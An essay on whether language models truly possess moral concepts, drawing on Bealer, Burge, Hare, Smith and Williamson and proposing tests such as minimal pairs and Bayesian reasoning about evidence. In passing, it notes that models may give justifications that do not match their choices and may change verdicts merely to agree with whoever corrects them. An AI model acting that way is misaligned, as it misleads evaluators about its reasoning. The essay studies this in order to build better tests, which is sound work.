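# Behavioral Evidence for Determinate Moral Concept Possession in Language Models

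## What is the difference between having a moral concept and using moral words well?

People use moral concepts when they judge an act wrong, an order unjust or a joke cruel. Having such a concept and using the matching word well usually go together, so nobody needs to distinguish them in daily life. But philosophers have described speakers who have one without the other. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the distinction harder to ignore because they use moral words very skillfully but learned to do so in a way no child does.

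### Where a model's moral vocabulary comes from

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, describe how training improves these probabilities. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text, measures how far its probabilities were from the token that actually came next, and slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce that error. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of writing. In a later stage, people compare answers and mark the better one, or another model grades answers against a written set of principles, and further training shifts the model toward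 answers that scored well.

Neither pretraining on human text nor training on human ratings directly aims at understanding. If a passage about a man who beats a dog for fun is followed by "That was", the model's prediction error shrinks when it gives "cruel" a high probability, whatever internal process produces that number. Human raters also see the answer and not the process. Fluent moral talk is therefore weak evidence that a model grasps moral concepts. An observation favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first, which here means the ratio P(fluent talk | grasp) / P(fluent talk | no grasp). Training on human text pushes both probabilities toward 1, so the ratio stays near 1. Models may still have moral concepts, since acquiring them may be the best way to predict moral talk, but settling the question requires evidence besides fluency.

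In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), researchers scored the explanations that 13 models gave for moral choices on a scale of stages of moral reasoning. All 13 clustered in stages 5 and 6, the top of the scale, a pattern far from the human one. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The researchers call their hypothesis "moral ventriloquism", which goes somewhat beyond the finding, since people also give lofty reasons for choices they made on other grounds, and nobody concludes that they have no concept of wrongness. Still, if a model's justifications can fail to match its choices, the justifications alone are poor evidence that it has moral concepts.

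Researchers disagree about what moral capacities models already have. Pock and colleagues hold that a model grasps human morality "in concept" before anyone tries to align it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models distinguish moral categories internally much as people do in their judgments, and concludes that models do more than mimic moral language. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also finds related but distinct moral categories inside models, but calls detecting moral content "a low bar" and attributes the structure to the statistics of the training text. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), leading models already show considerable normative competence, the capacity to judge and act in light of moral norms, though perhaps not enough for moral personhood. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*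 (2026) denies that models have moral competence in any sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

This dispute is partly about facts, but a good part of it comes from people meaning different things by "having a concept". For Pock and colleagues, the concept of fairness is just a web of associations, made up of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies fairness. On that definition, a model that has learned from enough text has the concept almost automatically, but on a stricter definition, whether it has the concept is still an open question.

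### Concepts, thin and thick

Scholars disagree about what concepts are. In *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, George Bealer (1998) takes them to be abstract objects that would exist even if nobody ever thought with them. Many psychologists take them to be representations in the mind. Both camps can agree that thoughts consist of concepts and that different words can express the same concept. An English speaker who calls a punishment "cruel" and a German speaker who calls it "grausam" are using the same concept. A parrot could learn to say "cruel" without having that concept.

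Moral concepts come in two broad kinds, thin and thick. A thin concept, such as *wrong*, evaluates an act but barely describes it. Someone who learns that an act was wrong learns that it deserves criticism, but almost nothing about whether it was a theft, a lie or a broken promise. A thick concept, such as *cruel*, also describes the act. A cruel act is bad, and it involves suffering that the person inflicted either willingly or without caring. The difference matters for models because the descriptive part of "cruel" leaves plain traces in a text (pain, a victim, a tormentor), while "wrong" appears in texts about nearly every subject.

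### Burge's patient and the two grades of possession

The cases philosophers most often use here come from Tyler Burge. A man has had arthritis for years and holds many true beliefs about it. One day he feels a pain in his thigh and asks his doctor whether the arthritis has spread there. It cannot have, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. In the version told in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind*, the patient simply gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. He takes the doctor to have corrected a belief about the disease he was worried about, which suggests that he was thinking about arthritis all along, with a faulty understanding of it.

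Burge then imagines the same man in a community that never singled out arthritis as a family of diseases. According to the passages from Burge on the MIT Open Learning Library, the man would then lack some and probably all of the thoughts that people now report with the word "arthritis". What he thinks would therefore depend partly on how those around him talk. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, replies that the argument falls far short of showing what its supporters, from rival camps in the philosophy of mind, have claimed for it. But McKinsey also describes the patient as having an imperfect grasp of the concept, which is the only point relevant here.

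Unlike the patient, who is mistaken, the speaker in Burge's other case has incomplete knowledge. The speaker talks about contracts and has beliefs about them, but does not know whether a contract must be in writing.

Bealer uses both cases to distinguish two grades of possession. A person has a concept *nominally* if she has beliefs, desires or other attitudes whose content includes it. The patient and the contract speaker both qualify. She has it *determinately* if she also has it without misunderstanding, without gaps, and not merely because other people habitually interpret her as having it. The last condition addresses the way adults attribute beliefs to animals and small children, often without supposing that any inner state matches the description. It matters for models too, because people say "The chatbot thinks lying is wrong" just as easily, and that ease is not evidence that the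 chatbot has the concept.

Bealer's definition mostly lists what full possession excludes, and *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), a Harvard course handout, calls it "not very revealing". Bealer too treats it as a starting point, and then analyzes possession through a person's intuitions, meaning how things seem to that person on reflection.

A speaker might also lack both grades of possession, using moral words wherever competent speakers would but without grasping what the words express. We can call this *skilled vocabulary use*. Even nominal possession requires attitudes such as beliefs, and it is controversial whether models have any. So a model could fall short of determinate possession in two ways. It could have the concept of wrongness but misunderstand it, like the patient, or it could have no thoughts about wrongness at all.

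Burge's cases have moral counterparts. Someone who believes that "wrong" means "illegal" resembles the arthritis patient, and someone with no idea whether a failure to act can ever be wrong resembles the contract speaker. But a doctor or a dictionary can settle where arthritis occurs, while nobody has the authority to settle whether it is wrong to eat meat. A person can be mistaken about meat, supposing there is a truth to be mistaken about, and still understand "wrong". Surprising opinions about which acts are wrong are therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding. An error about how the concept works, such as believing that two acts could be alike in every other way and yet only one be wrong, is better evidence.

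Burge has a third character who is closer to the worry about models. Bromwich (2013), in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, calls him Albert. Albert speaks good English and applies the word "sofa" to the same things as everyone else, but he has talked himself into a theory that sofas are works of art or religious objects and that most of them would collapse if anyone sat down. Bromwich concludes that a person can reliably apply a term correctly without understanding it, and that this includes moral terms. Albert's labeling hides his misunderstanding, but a different kind of question, such as what sofas are for, would reveal it. This is some encouragement to anyone who hopes to judge a speaker's grasp of a concept from their answers.

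### Hare's "inverted commas"

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that moral words can describe things by a community's shared standards, and that they also prescribe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that anyone who sincerely accepts "she ought to do it" thereby wants her to do it. A speaker can also use a moral word only to describe, which Hare called the "inverted commas" use. In this use, "good" means roughly "what people call good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong".

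Text prediction might produce a system that has learned only what people call good, since that is what the training text records. Such a system would still use "good" and "wrong" correctly, and greater accuracy would not reveal that it had learned nothing more. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, points out that a person who does not accept a society's moral code may interpret it better than those who do, much as an atheist may read Scripture better than a believer. Similarly, a model that applied common morality better than professional ethicists could still be only reporting what people call good.

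Lenman also shows that not everybody could talk this way. If all speakers meant by "good" only what their fellows consider good, they would mean what their fellows consider their fellows consider good, and so on without end. A reporter therefore needs other people who mean it. Training text includes many such people, so the regress does not rule out the inverted-commas reading for a model. We might still expect a pure reporter to falter on questions about which the community has not formed a view, although a good enough reporter could guess what people *would* say.

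The comparison may fail in two respects. First, the criminal understands "wrong" perfectly well but withholds commitment, so his case illustrates detachment more than ignorance, whereas the doubt about models is whether they understand the word at all. Second, Hare's diagnosis depends on internalism, the claim that sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation with it. Externalists think a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and not care. If they are right, a model's indifference, assuming we could say what that would be, would not affect its grasp of the concept.

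### Smith's blind speaker

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compares someone who applies moral words correctly but remains wholly unmoved to a person blind from birth. The blind person has a device that detects how surfaces reflect light and lets her feel the result through her skin, so she calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone who can see. Some philosophers say she has the concept of red, while others say that full command of color concepts requires being able to have the visual experiences. Both sides agree that she is reliable, so her reliability cannot settle the dispute. Smith thinks the same holds for the unmoved speaker. In a line that Bromwich quotes, he says such people "try to make moral judgements but fail".

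Lenman gives a stranger version, in which alien scientists who never eat investigate, out of pure curiosity, a property that happens to belong to exactly the things humans find delicious. Their results would be valuable to a chef, but the scientists still don't have the concept of deliciousness.

The parallel for a model would be a verdict (a moral judgment on a case, given as an answer or as a choice of action) that follows some stand-in for wrongness, such as the mention of a victim or a narrator's disapproving tone. The model errs when the stand-in and the wrongness don't coincide, and a careful tester can construct such cases. But if they always coincided, no list of correct answers would reveal the substitution. This makes Smith's case more troubling than Hare's for anyone who wants behavior to settle whether a model has a moral concept.

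How far the comparison with the blind speaker applies depends on what the moral counterpart of sight is. Smith's candidate is motivation, but it might also be sympathy or guilt. A philosopher who thinks moral concepts require only sensitivity to the right reasons will find no such counterpart missing, and so no ground for doubt. The model is also in a worse position than the blind speaker, because the blind speaker's device responds to the colored surfaces themselves, whereas a chatbot usually gets a description from someone who has already picked out the facts that matter. But moral reasons can be put into words far more fully than the look of red can, so it may be easier to learn "wrong" from text than "red".

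In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than Smith's earlier book assumed. If so, there may be several ordinary concepts of wrongness, and a model that seems to misunderstand one group's concept may understand another's reasonably well.

### Questions that could tell the difference

Casual conversation seldom puts to a model the kind of question that would catch Albert. Experimenters can do so on purpose, by controlling the cases and comparing the verdicts:

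- They can present novel cases, unlike anything in the training text, and borderline ones, where it is vague whether the concept applies. Received opinion gives least help there.
- They can reword a case and keep its morally relevant facts. The verdict should stay the same.
- Some constraints seem to bind anyone who has the concepts. Two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral fact (philosophers call this supervenience), and people are obliged to do only what they are able to do ("ought implies can"). A model's verdicts either respect these or they don't.
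- They can add a defeater, a further fact that cancels or weakens the support an earlier fact gave. Breaking a promise looks wrong until it emerges that the other person had released the promiser from it.
- They can compare thin judgments with thick ones, checking whether what a model calls cruel or brave bears in a sensible way on what it calls wrong or right.
- They can ask how confident a model is. Someone who understands "wrong" should be surer about torture for fun than about a question on which informed and careful people disagree.

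## What does full possession of a concept require, and what should it lead us to observe?

Determinate possession has so far been defined as the absence of errors and gaps, which is hard to look for. To define it positively, Bealer asks what a person who fully has a concept could find out just by thinking about it, and he begins his argument with shapes.

### The question about triangles

Suppose someone has used the word "polygon" only for pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures. By chance, they have never applied the word to a triangle or a rectangle, nor refused to. Their usage fits two properties equally well, being a closed plane figure and being a closed plane figure with five or more sides. We could tell which one they mean by asking whether a triangle is a polygon, but not by watching them apply the word to more pentagons.

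Bealer (1998), in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, retells the story with an invented word, "multigon". The woman who introduces it is attentive and has a good memory, and Bealer stipulates that her word expresses one definite concept, which she possesses determinately. If her concept is the broad one, it will seem to her, when she first considers the question, that a triangle could be a multigon, and if it is the narrow one, that a triangle could not. Bealer thinks that if this didn't happen, we should say that she had no determinate concept or that her mind was not working normally.

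A skeptic may suspect that she makes up the answer on the spot, and that her word had no settled meaning for triangles until then. Bealer rules this out in his story by stipulating that she has a definite concept. We cannot stipulate this in a real case, because we are trying to find out whether the speaker has one.

Bealer generalizes from the example by taking as test propositions what he calls *property identities*, statements of the form "the property of being F = the property of being A", together with their denials. The first version of the analysis is then:

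x determinately possesses the concept of being F if and only if, for every test identity p about F, x would have intuitions that imply p exactly when p is true.

### From "would" to "could settle"

Bealer soon drops the word "would" from his formula. The intuitions people would have depend on which questions they consider, which the formula doesn't specify. They also depend on how clever and attentive people are, since a tired person may answer a hard question wrongly or not at all. And they depend on the laws of psychology, which could have been different, while an analysis of possession should hold whatever those laws are.

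One of Bealer's examples is a tribe whose members fall asleep whenever anyone tries to get them to consider the decisive question about one of their own sentences, so they would never answer it. In a harsher version, the laws of nature guarantee that every attempt to improve their minds ends in coma and death. Bealer holds that they may still understand the sentence perfectly well, because beings in the same epistemic situation but with better minds are possible, and those beings would answer correctly.

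So Bealer replaces "would have the intuition" with "could settle the question stably". Settling a question is a long process in which the person collects intuitions about cases and principles, builds the best theory of them, tests it against further intuitions and starts again, picking up new concepts on the way. The verdict may change several times, and it is stable once no improvement would change it again.

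Two things can improve. One is the level *l* of the person's cognitive conditions, such as intelligence, attentiveness and memory. The other is the conceptual repertoire *c*, the stock of concepts the person has to think with. A third letter, *m*, stands for a mode of understanding, which might be full understanding, understanding with gaps or misunderstanding. Let

x, l, c ⊨ₘ p

mean that x, at level l and with repertoire c, goes through the process and arrives at a theory that affirms p, while understanding p in mode m throughout. Then x settles p with *a priori stability*, written x ⊢ₘ p, when

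∃l ∃c [ (x, l, c ⊨ₘ p) and □ ∀l′ > l ∀c′ ⊃ c (x, l′, c′ ⊨ₘ p) ].

The box □ means "necessarily", and the part after it covers any attempt x might make under those better conditions. The formula means that once x's cognitive conditions and stock of concepts reach some level, improving them further would never change x's verdict on p. Bealer draws this as a graph, with conceptual repertoires on the horizontal axis and cognitive conditions on the vertical axis. The verdict is the same at every point northeast of (c, l). Once x no longer understands p in mode m, later verdicts do not count.

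### The final analysis

We could now say that full understanding is the mode in which p is true exactly when x could settle that it is. But this asks too much. Water is H₂O, and no amount of reflection would reveal it to someone who had never done chemistry. After repairs, Bealer ends with this: *determinateness* is the mode m such that, necessarily, for every x and every proposition p that x understands in mode m,

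- (a) correctness: ◇(x ⊢ₘ p) → p. If x could stably settle that p, then p is true.
- (b.i) categorial mastery: p → ◇(x ⊢ₘ p has a true counterpart), where p is a property identity. If p is true, x could stably settle that some counterpart of p is true.
- (b.ii) truth-absorption: p → ◇(x believes p in mode m), where p is something x could believe. If p is true, x could come to believe it without any change in the way x understands it.

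The diamond ◇ means "possibly", and the same conditions hold for not-p.

The word "counterpart" is needed for cases like water. Philosophers imagine a twin Earth that looks just like ours, except that the stuff in its rivers has a different chemical makeup, XYZ. Its inhabitants' thought "water is XYZ" is the counterpart of our thought "water is H₂O". Nobody can work out our water's chemistry by thought alone, but someone who understands "water" can work out that it might have a hidden composition of some such kind, and that if our water is all H₂O, a lookalike made of XYZ would not be water. The concept of a drink works differently, since anything potable that quenches thirst is a drink, whatever its chemistry. Bealer uses "categorial mastery" to mean knowing what sort of thing a concept picks out, and so which facts would matter to it.

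Truth-absorption covers cases like that of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who confessed that he could not tell a beech from an elm. He knew that both were trees but little else about them, and no amount of reflection would have helped. Learning enough facts would have changed his understanding from partial to full. Someone who already understands "beech" fully can go on learning facts about beeches forever without any such change.

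Moral concepts are simpler in one way. Bealer lists "good", "fair" and "ought" among the words whose meaning does not depend on the speaker's surroundings, unlike that of "water". For such words we don't need to bring in counterparts, and a person with full understanding could settle the identities themselves. Some moral realists would disagree, because they think "good" picks out a natural property much as "water" does. Bealer's claim is very strong. Some utilitarians hold that to be wrong just is to produce less happiness than one could have. If Bealer is right, anyone who fully understood that statement could, given a good enough mind, discover whether it is true.

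Bealer holds that if no possible improvement would settle the continuum hypothesis, an old problem about the sizes of infinite sets, then people do not completely understand "set" or "member of a set". On the same analysis, a moral question that stayed open under every improvement would show that we have an incomplete grasp of some concept in it, unless the question was too vague to have an answer.

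A person can fully possess the concept of wrongness without ever having heard of utilitarianism. They only need to fully understand at least one proposition that contains the concept. Some commentators took Bealer to mean that nobody could have the concept without a view on utilitarianism, but Bealer (1998) replies in *Concept Possession* that they mistook the scope of the claim. The three clauses describe a mode of understanding, and they apply only to propositions that a person already understands in that mode.

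### "Wrong", or only "against the rules"?

Imagine a woman named Ana who has called many acts "wrong", all of them thefts, frauds, assaults and the like. Every one was wrong, and every one was also against the rules in force where it happened. Her record therefore fits two properties, as the record for "polygon" did, and asking her about another theft is like showing her another pentagon. The identity to test is

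p: the property of being wrong = the property of being against the rules in force.

A question can decide it only if it concerns a case where one property is present and the other is absent. Suppose a country's law lets masters beat their servants, and a master beats one for his own amusement. Ana is asked whether this is wrong. If it seems to her that it is, her intuition implies not-p, as it should if she understands wrongness. If it seems to her that nothing wrong happened because the law allowed it, then she has been using "wrong" for whatever the law forbids.

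That second answer would still have two possible explanations. Ana might fully possess the concept of being against the rules and mistakenly use the word "wrong" for it. Or she might have been thinking about wrongness all along but misunderstood it, as the arthritis patient misunderstood his disease. Her response to being corrected would probably show which explanation is right. In the first case, we would expect her to say that she had misused the word, and in the second, that she had been mistaken about what makes acts wrong.

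Even if Ana answers correctly, she might mean "harmful", because the beating was both harmful and wrong. To exclude that, a tester would need another question, perhaps about a betrayal that hurts nobody. Each question rules out only some of the rival meanings. Whether this could go on forever is the puzzle about rule-following associated with Wittgenstein and Kripke. Bealer thinks the correctness and completeness clauses together can solve it.

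### Beliefs learned by rote

Putting Ana's question to a language model poses a problem because the training text contains many statements that slavery was legal and wrong, and a model could answer correctly by relying on those alone.

Bealer discusses the human version of this when he asks whether full possession requires categorial mastery in addition to truth-absorption. He suspects it does. A person might adopt beliefs from trusted texts without those beliefs affecting their intuitions. We know that belief and intuition can conflict, because one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer after we have measured both, and some principles still seem true after we have seen them lead to paradox. So a person could go on absorbing truths about a concept by rote indefinitely while having mistaken intuitions, or none, about how it works. That person would not fully possess the concept.

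No one can intuit whether a particular tree is a beech, so for a concept like *beech*, a good enough set of beliefs learned from books can suffice for full possession. Intuition does contribute to moral concepts, and Bealer's rule is that where there are such intuitions, they prevail. If that is right, reading alone might bring a model nearer to full possession of *beech* than of *wrong*, even though it has never seen a tree.

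A model that had merely learned the sentence "Legal acts can be wrong" by rote would repeat it when asked, but might still treat legality as decisive in cases that do not resemble the famous examples. A tester can therefore ask for the principle and for verdicts on a few cases with invented laws, and compare them. A mismatch would be evidence against categorial mastery, but weaker evidence than it seems, since people also fail to apply principles they understand.

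Bealer also allows that concept possession may come in degrees. His analysis describes full possession, which perhaps nobody has of the concept "wrong". If so, it would be unfair to judge a model's lapses by that standard without asking people the same questions.

### What a tester should expect to see

The correctness clause concerns the judgments a subject eventually reaches, so it allows mistakes along the way. The mistakes that count against full possession are those that survive longer reflection, a clearer description of the case and an explanation of any missing concept. P(mistake | full possession) should fall as these conditions improve, while P(mistake | misunderstanding) need not. Experimenters can improve a model's position slightly on both of Bealer's axes by letting it reason at length before it answers and by explaining unfamiliar concepts. Substituting a stronger model is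 more doubtful, because Bealer lets another individual stand in for x only if that individual starts in the same epistemic situation, and different training may put the stronger model in a different one.

A judge with categorial mastery should correctly answer questions about how the concept works, such as whether a majority vote could make a cruel act right, even if the judge has never met those questions before. Bealer gives an example from teaching. Students who have never studied logic hear the sentence "Necessarily, the number of planets is greater than seven." At first they have no belief about whether it is ambiguous. After some thought, the good ones have the intuition that it can mean either that a certain number must exceed seven, which is true, or that there had to be more than seven planets, which is false. They then form the belief that it is ambiguous. An answer reached this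 way is much better evidence than one the speaker could have looked up, but it is much harder to be sure that a system that has read so much reached its answer this way.

For Bealer, full possession also requires a person's intuitions to follow the "contour of vagueness", at least where there is a fact about what is vague. So a judge who understands "cruel" should hesitate when it really is unclear whether a remark was cruel, and definite answers in every case would count against the judge's understanding.

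To test for truth-absorption, we can tell someone a moral truth and observe which of their verdicts change. A person who understands "wrong" and learns that a certain legal practice is wrong will change their view of that practice and of practices like it. If Ana, on her worse answer, learned that legal acts can be wrong, it would unsettle her verdicts on every subject where law and morality differ. When one elementary truth forces someone to revise so many verdicts, their earlier grasp of the concept was probably defective. Experimenters could run the same test on a model, though a model may also change its verdicts merely because it tends to agree with whoever corrects it.

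All of this evidence is indirect. The clauses concern what a judge *could* settle, but a test records only what the judge says. Stability requires a verdict to hold for every better mind and every larger repertoire, and a test samples only a few of these. A verdict may also change because the judge's understanding has shifted, in which case the new verdict is no longer part of the same process. So a tester can excuse any failure by blaming poor conditions, and can doubt any success by supposing that a later improvement would overturn it. The excuse becomes less convincing each time conditions improve and the mistake remains.

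An answer also need not express an intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of surveys about philosophical cases includes the worry that many responses are guesses, hunches or inferences. That worry arises even for people, who certainly have intuitions, and it is an open question whether anything ever *seems* true to a language model.

Bealer calls an experiment on the connection between intuition and truth "misconceived", because humanity only approaches the necessary conditions, and does so collectively over generations. But his objection concerns a general thesis about intuition. Answers to well-chosen cases can still help answer the much more modest question of whether a particular speaker has confused "wrong" with "against the rules".

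### Who fully possesses the concept now?

Alexander Sarch (2010) argues that Bealer's theory, even if true, would not show that philosophers can answer the central questions of philosophy by reflecting on their intuitions. He also argues that the theory has serious problems. Bealer would reply to the first objection that he claims only that such answers are possible in principle, perhaps for creatures with better minds than ours. He adds as a premise that most central philosophical concepts *can* be possessed determinately, and says it would be ad hoc to deny this.

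The first charge does not undermine the analysis for our purposes, because the analysis could be a correct account of possession even if it is a poor defense of philosophy. But the charge does show that a thinker may have a concept and still be far from knowing the answers to questions that involve it. Even a complete grasp of "wrong" would guarantee only that some improved version of the thinker could settle certain questions.

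*A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* raises a related worry that seems to me more serious for anyone who designs tests. Bealer's argument supports people's current intuitions only if they already fully possess the relevant concepts. The handout objects that this is nearly circular, because our intuitions about what is permissible are evidence if they are reliable, and they are reliable if we fully understand permissibility. A tester who marks a model's answers has the same problem. The answer key comes from people's intuitions, so the test measures agreement with those people, and it measures understanding only to the extent that they understand the concept themselves. This is a reason to use questions whose answers almost no one who understands the questions would dispute.

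### Experts who say no

Timothy Williamson (2007) argues against the idea that understanding a sentence can guarantee that one accepts it. On that idea, anyone who grasps the thought that every vixen is a female fox must assent to it. Williamson describes two competent English speakers who don't. One thinks the sentence is true only if there are some vixens, and believes, because of a conspiracy theory, that there are none. The other has a theory of vagueness on which borderline foxes keep the sentence from being true. Both know what "vixen" means, but they withhold assent because of their unusual views about logic and, in the first case, about whether vixens exist. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls the argument "devastating" against strict links between understanding and assent.

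Williamson's experts have counterparts in moral philosophy. Some philosophers have studied "ought implies can" closely and rejected it, and it would be absurd to say that they don't understand "obliged". So if a model denies such a principle when asked, the denial alone doesn't show that it lacks the concept.

Bealer's analysis is partly protected here because it never requires assent. The vixen skeptic may still feel the pull of the sentence he rejects, just as a person who has measured the lines still sees one as longer. Other defenders of a link between understanding and acceptance have similarly retreated to what a thinker finds compelling when considering the sentence alone, without background theories. But after this retreat, one can blame almost any denial on a theory. We should therefore put more weight on verdicts about particular cases, which a judge's theories are less likely to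 affect. Another reason to do so, which Bealer gives, is that philosophers already treat intuitions about concrete cases as better evidence than intuitions about general principles.

Bealer and Williamson still disagree about two experts who would never converge, however much their minds improved. Bealer has to say that at least one of them does not fully understand the question, while Williamson can say that both fully understand it and one is wrong. I find Williamson's description more natural for moral disputes, where lifelong disagreement between thoughtful people is ordinary. But Bealer can answer that no actual dispute has come close to the conditions he has in mind.

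### Possession as a role in reasoning

The main rival to Bealer's approach focuses on what a thinker does with a concept rather than on intuition. In its simplest form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the abilities view, having the concept *cat* might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Christopher Peacocke's account of the concept *and* is the standard example of the inferential part. On this account, having the concept is, roughly, finding it compelling, without needing further reason, to infer a conjunction from two claims and to infer each claim from the conjunction. Bealer objects that Peacocke explains possession one concept at a time and never says what it is in general.

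Wedgwood, in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, extends the approach to ethics, where the important role is practical. Someone who judges that one option is better than another is thereby committed to preferring it. Wedgwood claims that a role like this is enough to distinguish a moral term's meaning from other meanings and to determine which property, if any, the term stands for. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". On one of their two readings of what competence with a thin moral term involves, the account gives no warrant for saying that the term stands for a normative property at all. Two communities might both use "wrong" to guide what they do yet condemn entirely different acts, and the guiding role alone does not obviously determine which property either community is talking about.

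In *Having Concepts*, Fodor rejects any account on which having a concept consists in sorting things or recognizing inferences as valid. He holds that to have the concept of a cat is to be able to think about cats *as such*. Sorting can't always show which concept a person is using. Every triangle is a trilateral (a figure with three sides) and vice versa, so a person who sorts figures perfectly could be thinking of their angles or of their sides. Fodor's alternative may be true, but it gives a tester almost nothing to look for.

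Bealer and Wedgwood differ in at least one way that a tester could take into account. Bealer's clauses contain no requirement about motivation or action. Answering a critic, he points out that many basketball coaches are too uncoordinated to execute a fast break, and that it would be odd to call them conceptually deficient. By the same reasoning, a model that recognized wrong acts and did them anyway could fully grasp wrongness, and externalists would agree. For Wedgwood, a model that judged an act wrong but gave that judgment no weight in deciding what to do would fail to use the concept as its role requires. A test that only collects a model's opinions therefore leaves out the part of moral thinking that matters most on Wedgwood's account, so experimenters who want evidence that both sides would accept also need to look at the model's choices.

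## When do correct answers count as evidence of grasp?

A language model might answer Ana's question about the beaten servant correctly because it grasps wrongness, or merely because its training data included a lot of writing about slavery. The correct answer is evidence of grasp only to the extent that a model that used moral words skillfully without grasping wrongness would probably have answered differently.

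### The arithmetic of a passed test

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that before the test we give a model a 0.3 probability of grasping a moral concept and a 0.7 probability of only being skilled with the word. (It might also be somewhere in between, like the arthritis patient, but two possibilities are enough to show the reasoning.) If the model grasps the concept, it has a 0.9 chance of passing. Let *s* be the chance that word skill alone would pass. Bayes' theorem then gives

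P(grasp | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × s).

| Chance that word skill alone passes (s) | Probability of grasp after a pass | Probability of grasp after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

When s is 0.9, passing the test provides no evidence of grasp, however difficult the test looks. People can reasonably dispute the starting probability of 0.3. A skeptic who started at 0.05 would reach only 0.32 after the model passed the strictest of these tests. But people with different starting probabilities can still agree on the strength of the evidence, because it depends only on the ratio of 0.9 to s.

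Nobody knows s, the chance that a language model without the concept would pass the test. A tester can get a rough lower limit by giving the same questions to something that plainly lacks the concept, such as a program that counts approving and disapproving words. If that program passes half the time, a language model with no moral concepts would presumably pass more often.

Asking more questions of the same kind adds little evidence if one shortcut can answer them all. For example, ten questions might all describe a strong person hurting a weak one, and the shortcut "condemn whatever happens to a victim" would answer every one. If a merely skilled model has a 0.6 chance of having learned the shortcut, it has about a 0.6 chance of passing the whole set. Assuming that a model with grasp still has a 0.9 chance of passing them all, ten passes raise the probability of grasp to 0.39, the same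 as one pass. A tester who mistook the passes for independent evidence would multiply the odds of grasp by 0.9/0.6 ten times and arrive at a probability of 0.96. Passing four tests that really were independent, because each required a different shortcut, would raise the probability to 0.68.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 easy prompts, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families, because four versions of one puzzle should not be counted as four separate puzzles.

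### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

Researchers have seldom designed moral tests to keep s low. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note that existing evaluations focus primarily on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen cases. A model trained on human writing should do well on such evaluations whether or not it has the concepts.

Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in their 2026 *Nature* roadmap for evaluating the moral competence of language models. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that "you can perform well but not understand." May doubts that current systems are morally competent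 but thinks future ones might be.

Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle the *facsimile problem*. A model that seems to be reasoning about a moral question may only be reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express.

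Moral competence in this sense differs somewhat from possessing moral concepts. A person can fully understand "wrong" and still judge a friend's conduct out of loyalty, ignoring the relevant facts. But if a model's verdicts never depended on morally relevant facts, there would seem to be little reason to credit it with the concept.

The roadmap calls for adversarial tests, which are designed to make a facsimile fail. It also recommends building each question from interchangeable parts, some morally relevant and some not, to see which ones change the model's verdict. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. If a model's verdict changes with the party but not with the weekday, that is positive evidence of competence.

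Haas and colleagues also discuss pluralism, the fact that moral norms vary between cultures and domains. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes this as the most troublesome of their challenges, because a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. This seems to weaken claims about a model's values more than claims about its concepts. An actor who plays a utilitarian one night and a strict Kantian the next may understand "wrong" equally well in both roles. But a tester who compares two verdicts should make sure the model gave both from the same moral perspective.

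### Four ways to pass without grasp

A model that only imitates a grasp of moral concepts could pass a moral test because it has memorized the case, reacts to particular words, predicts what graders will approve, or agrees with the user. Each possibility requires a different precaution.

Models have in effect memorized the internet, as UAB Reporter puts it, including the moral puzzles that experts wrote for people and the published discussion of the answers. So a tester needs unpublished cases. Their structure should also be new, since the trolley problem is still recognizable when the trolley is changed to a tram.

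Testers can use minimal pairs, two cases that differ in one controlled respect, to check whether a model is reacting only to particular words. For example, a nurse gives a patient an injection that he asked for in one case and refused in the other. The two descriptions share nearly all their words, so a model that reacts only to "nurse", "patient" and "injection" will treat them alike. A model that distinguishes them might still have learned only that "refused" tends to precede condemnation. The tester can check this by adding a misleading cue. In this version, the patient refused his breakfast, and the nurse then gave him the injection he had asked for. A model that condemns the nurse here was probably reacting to the word "refused".

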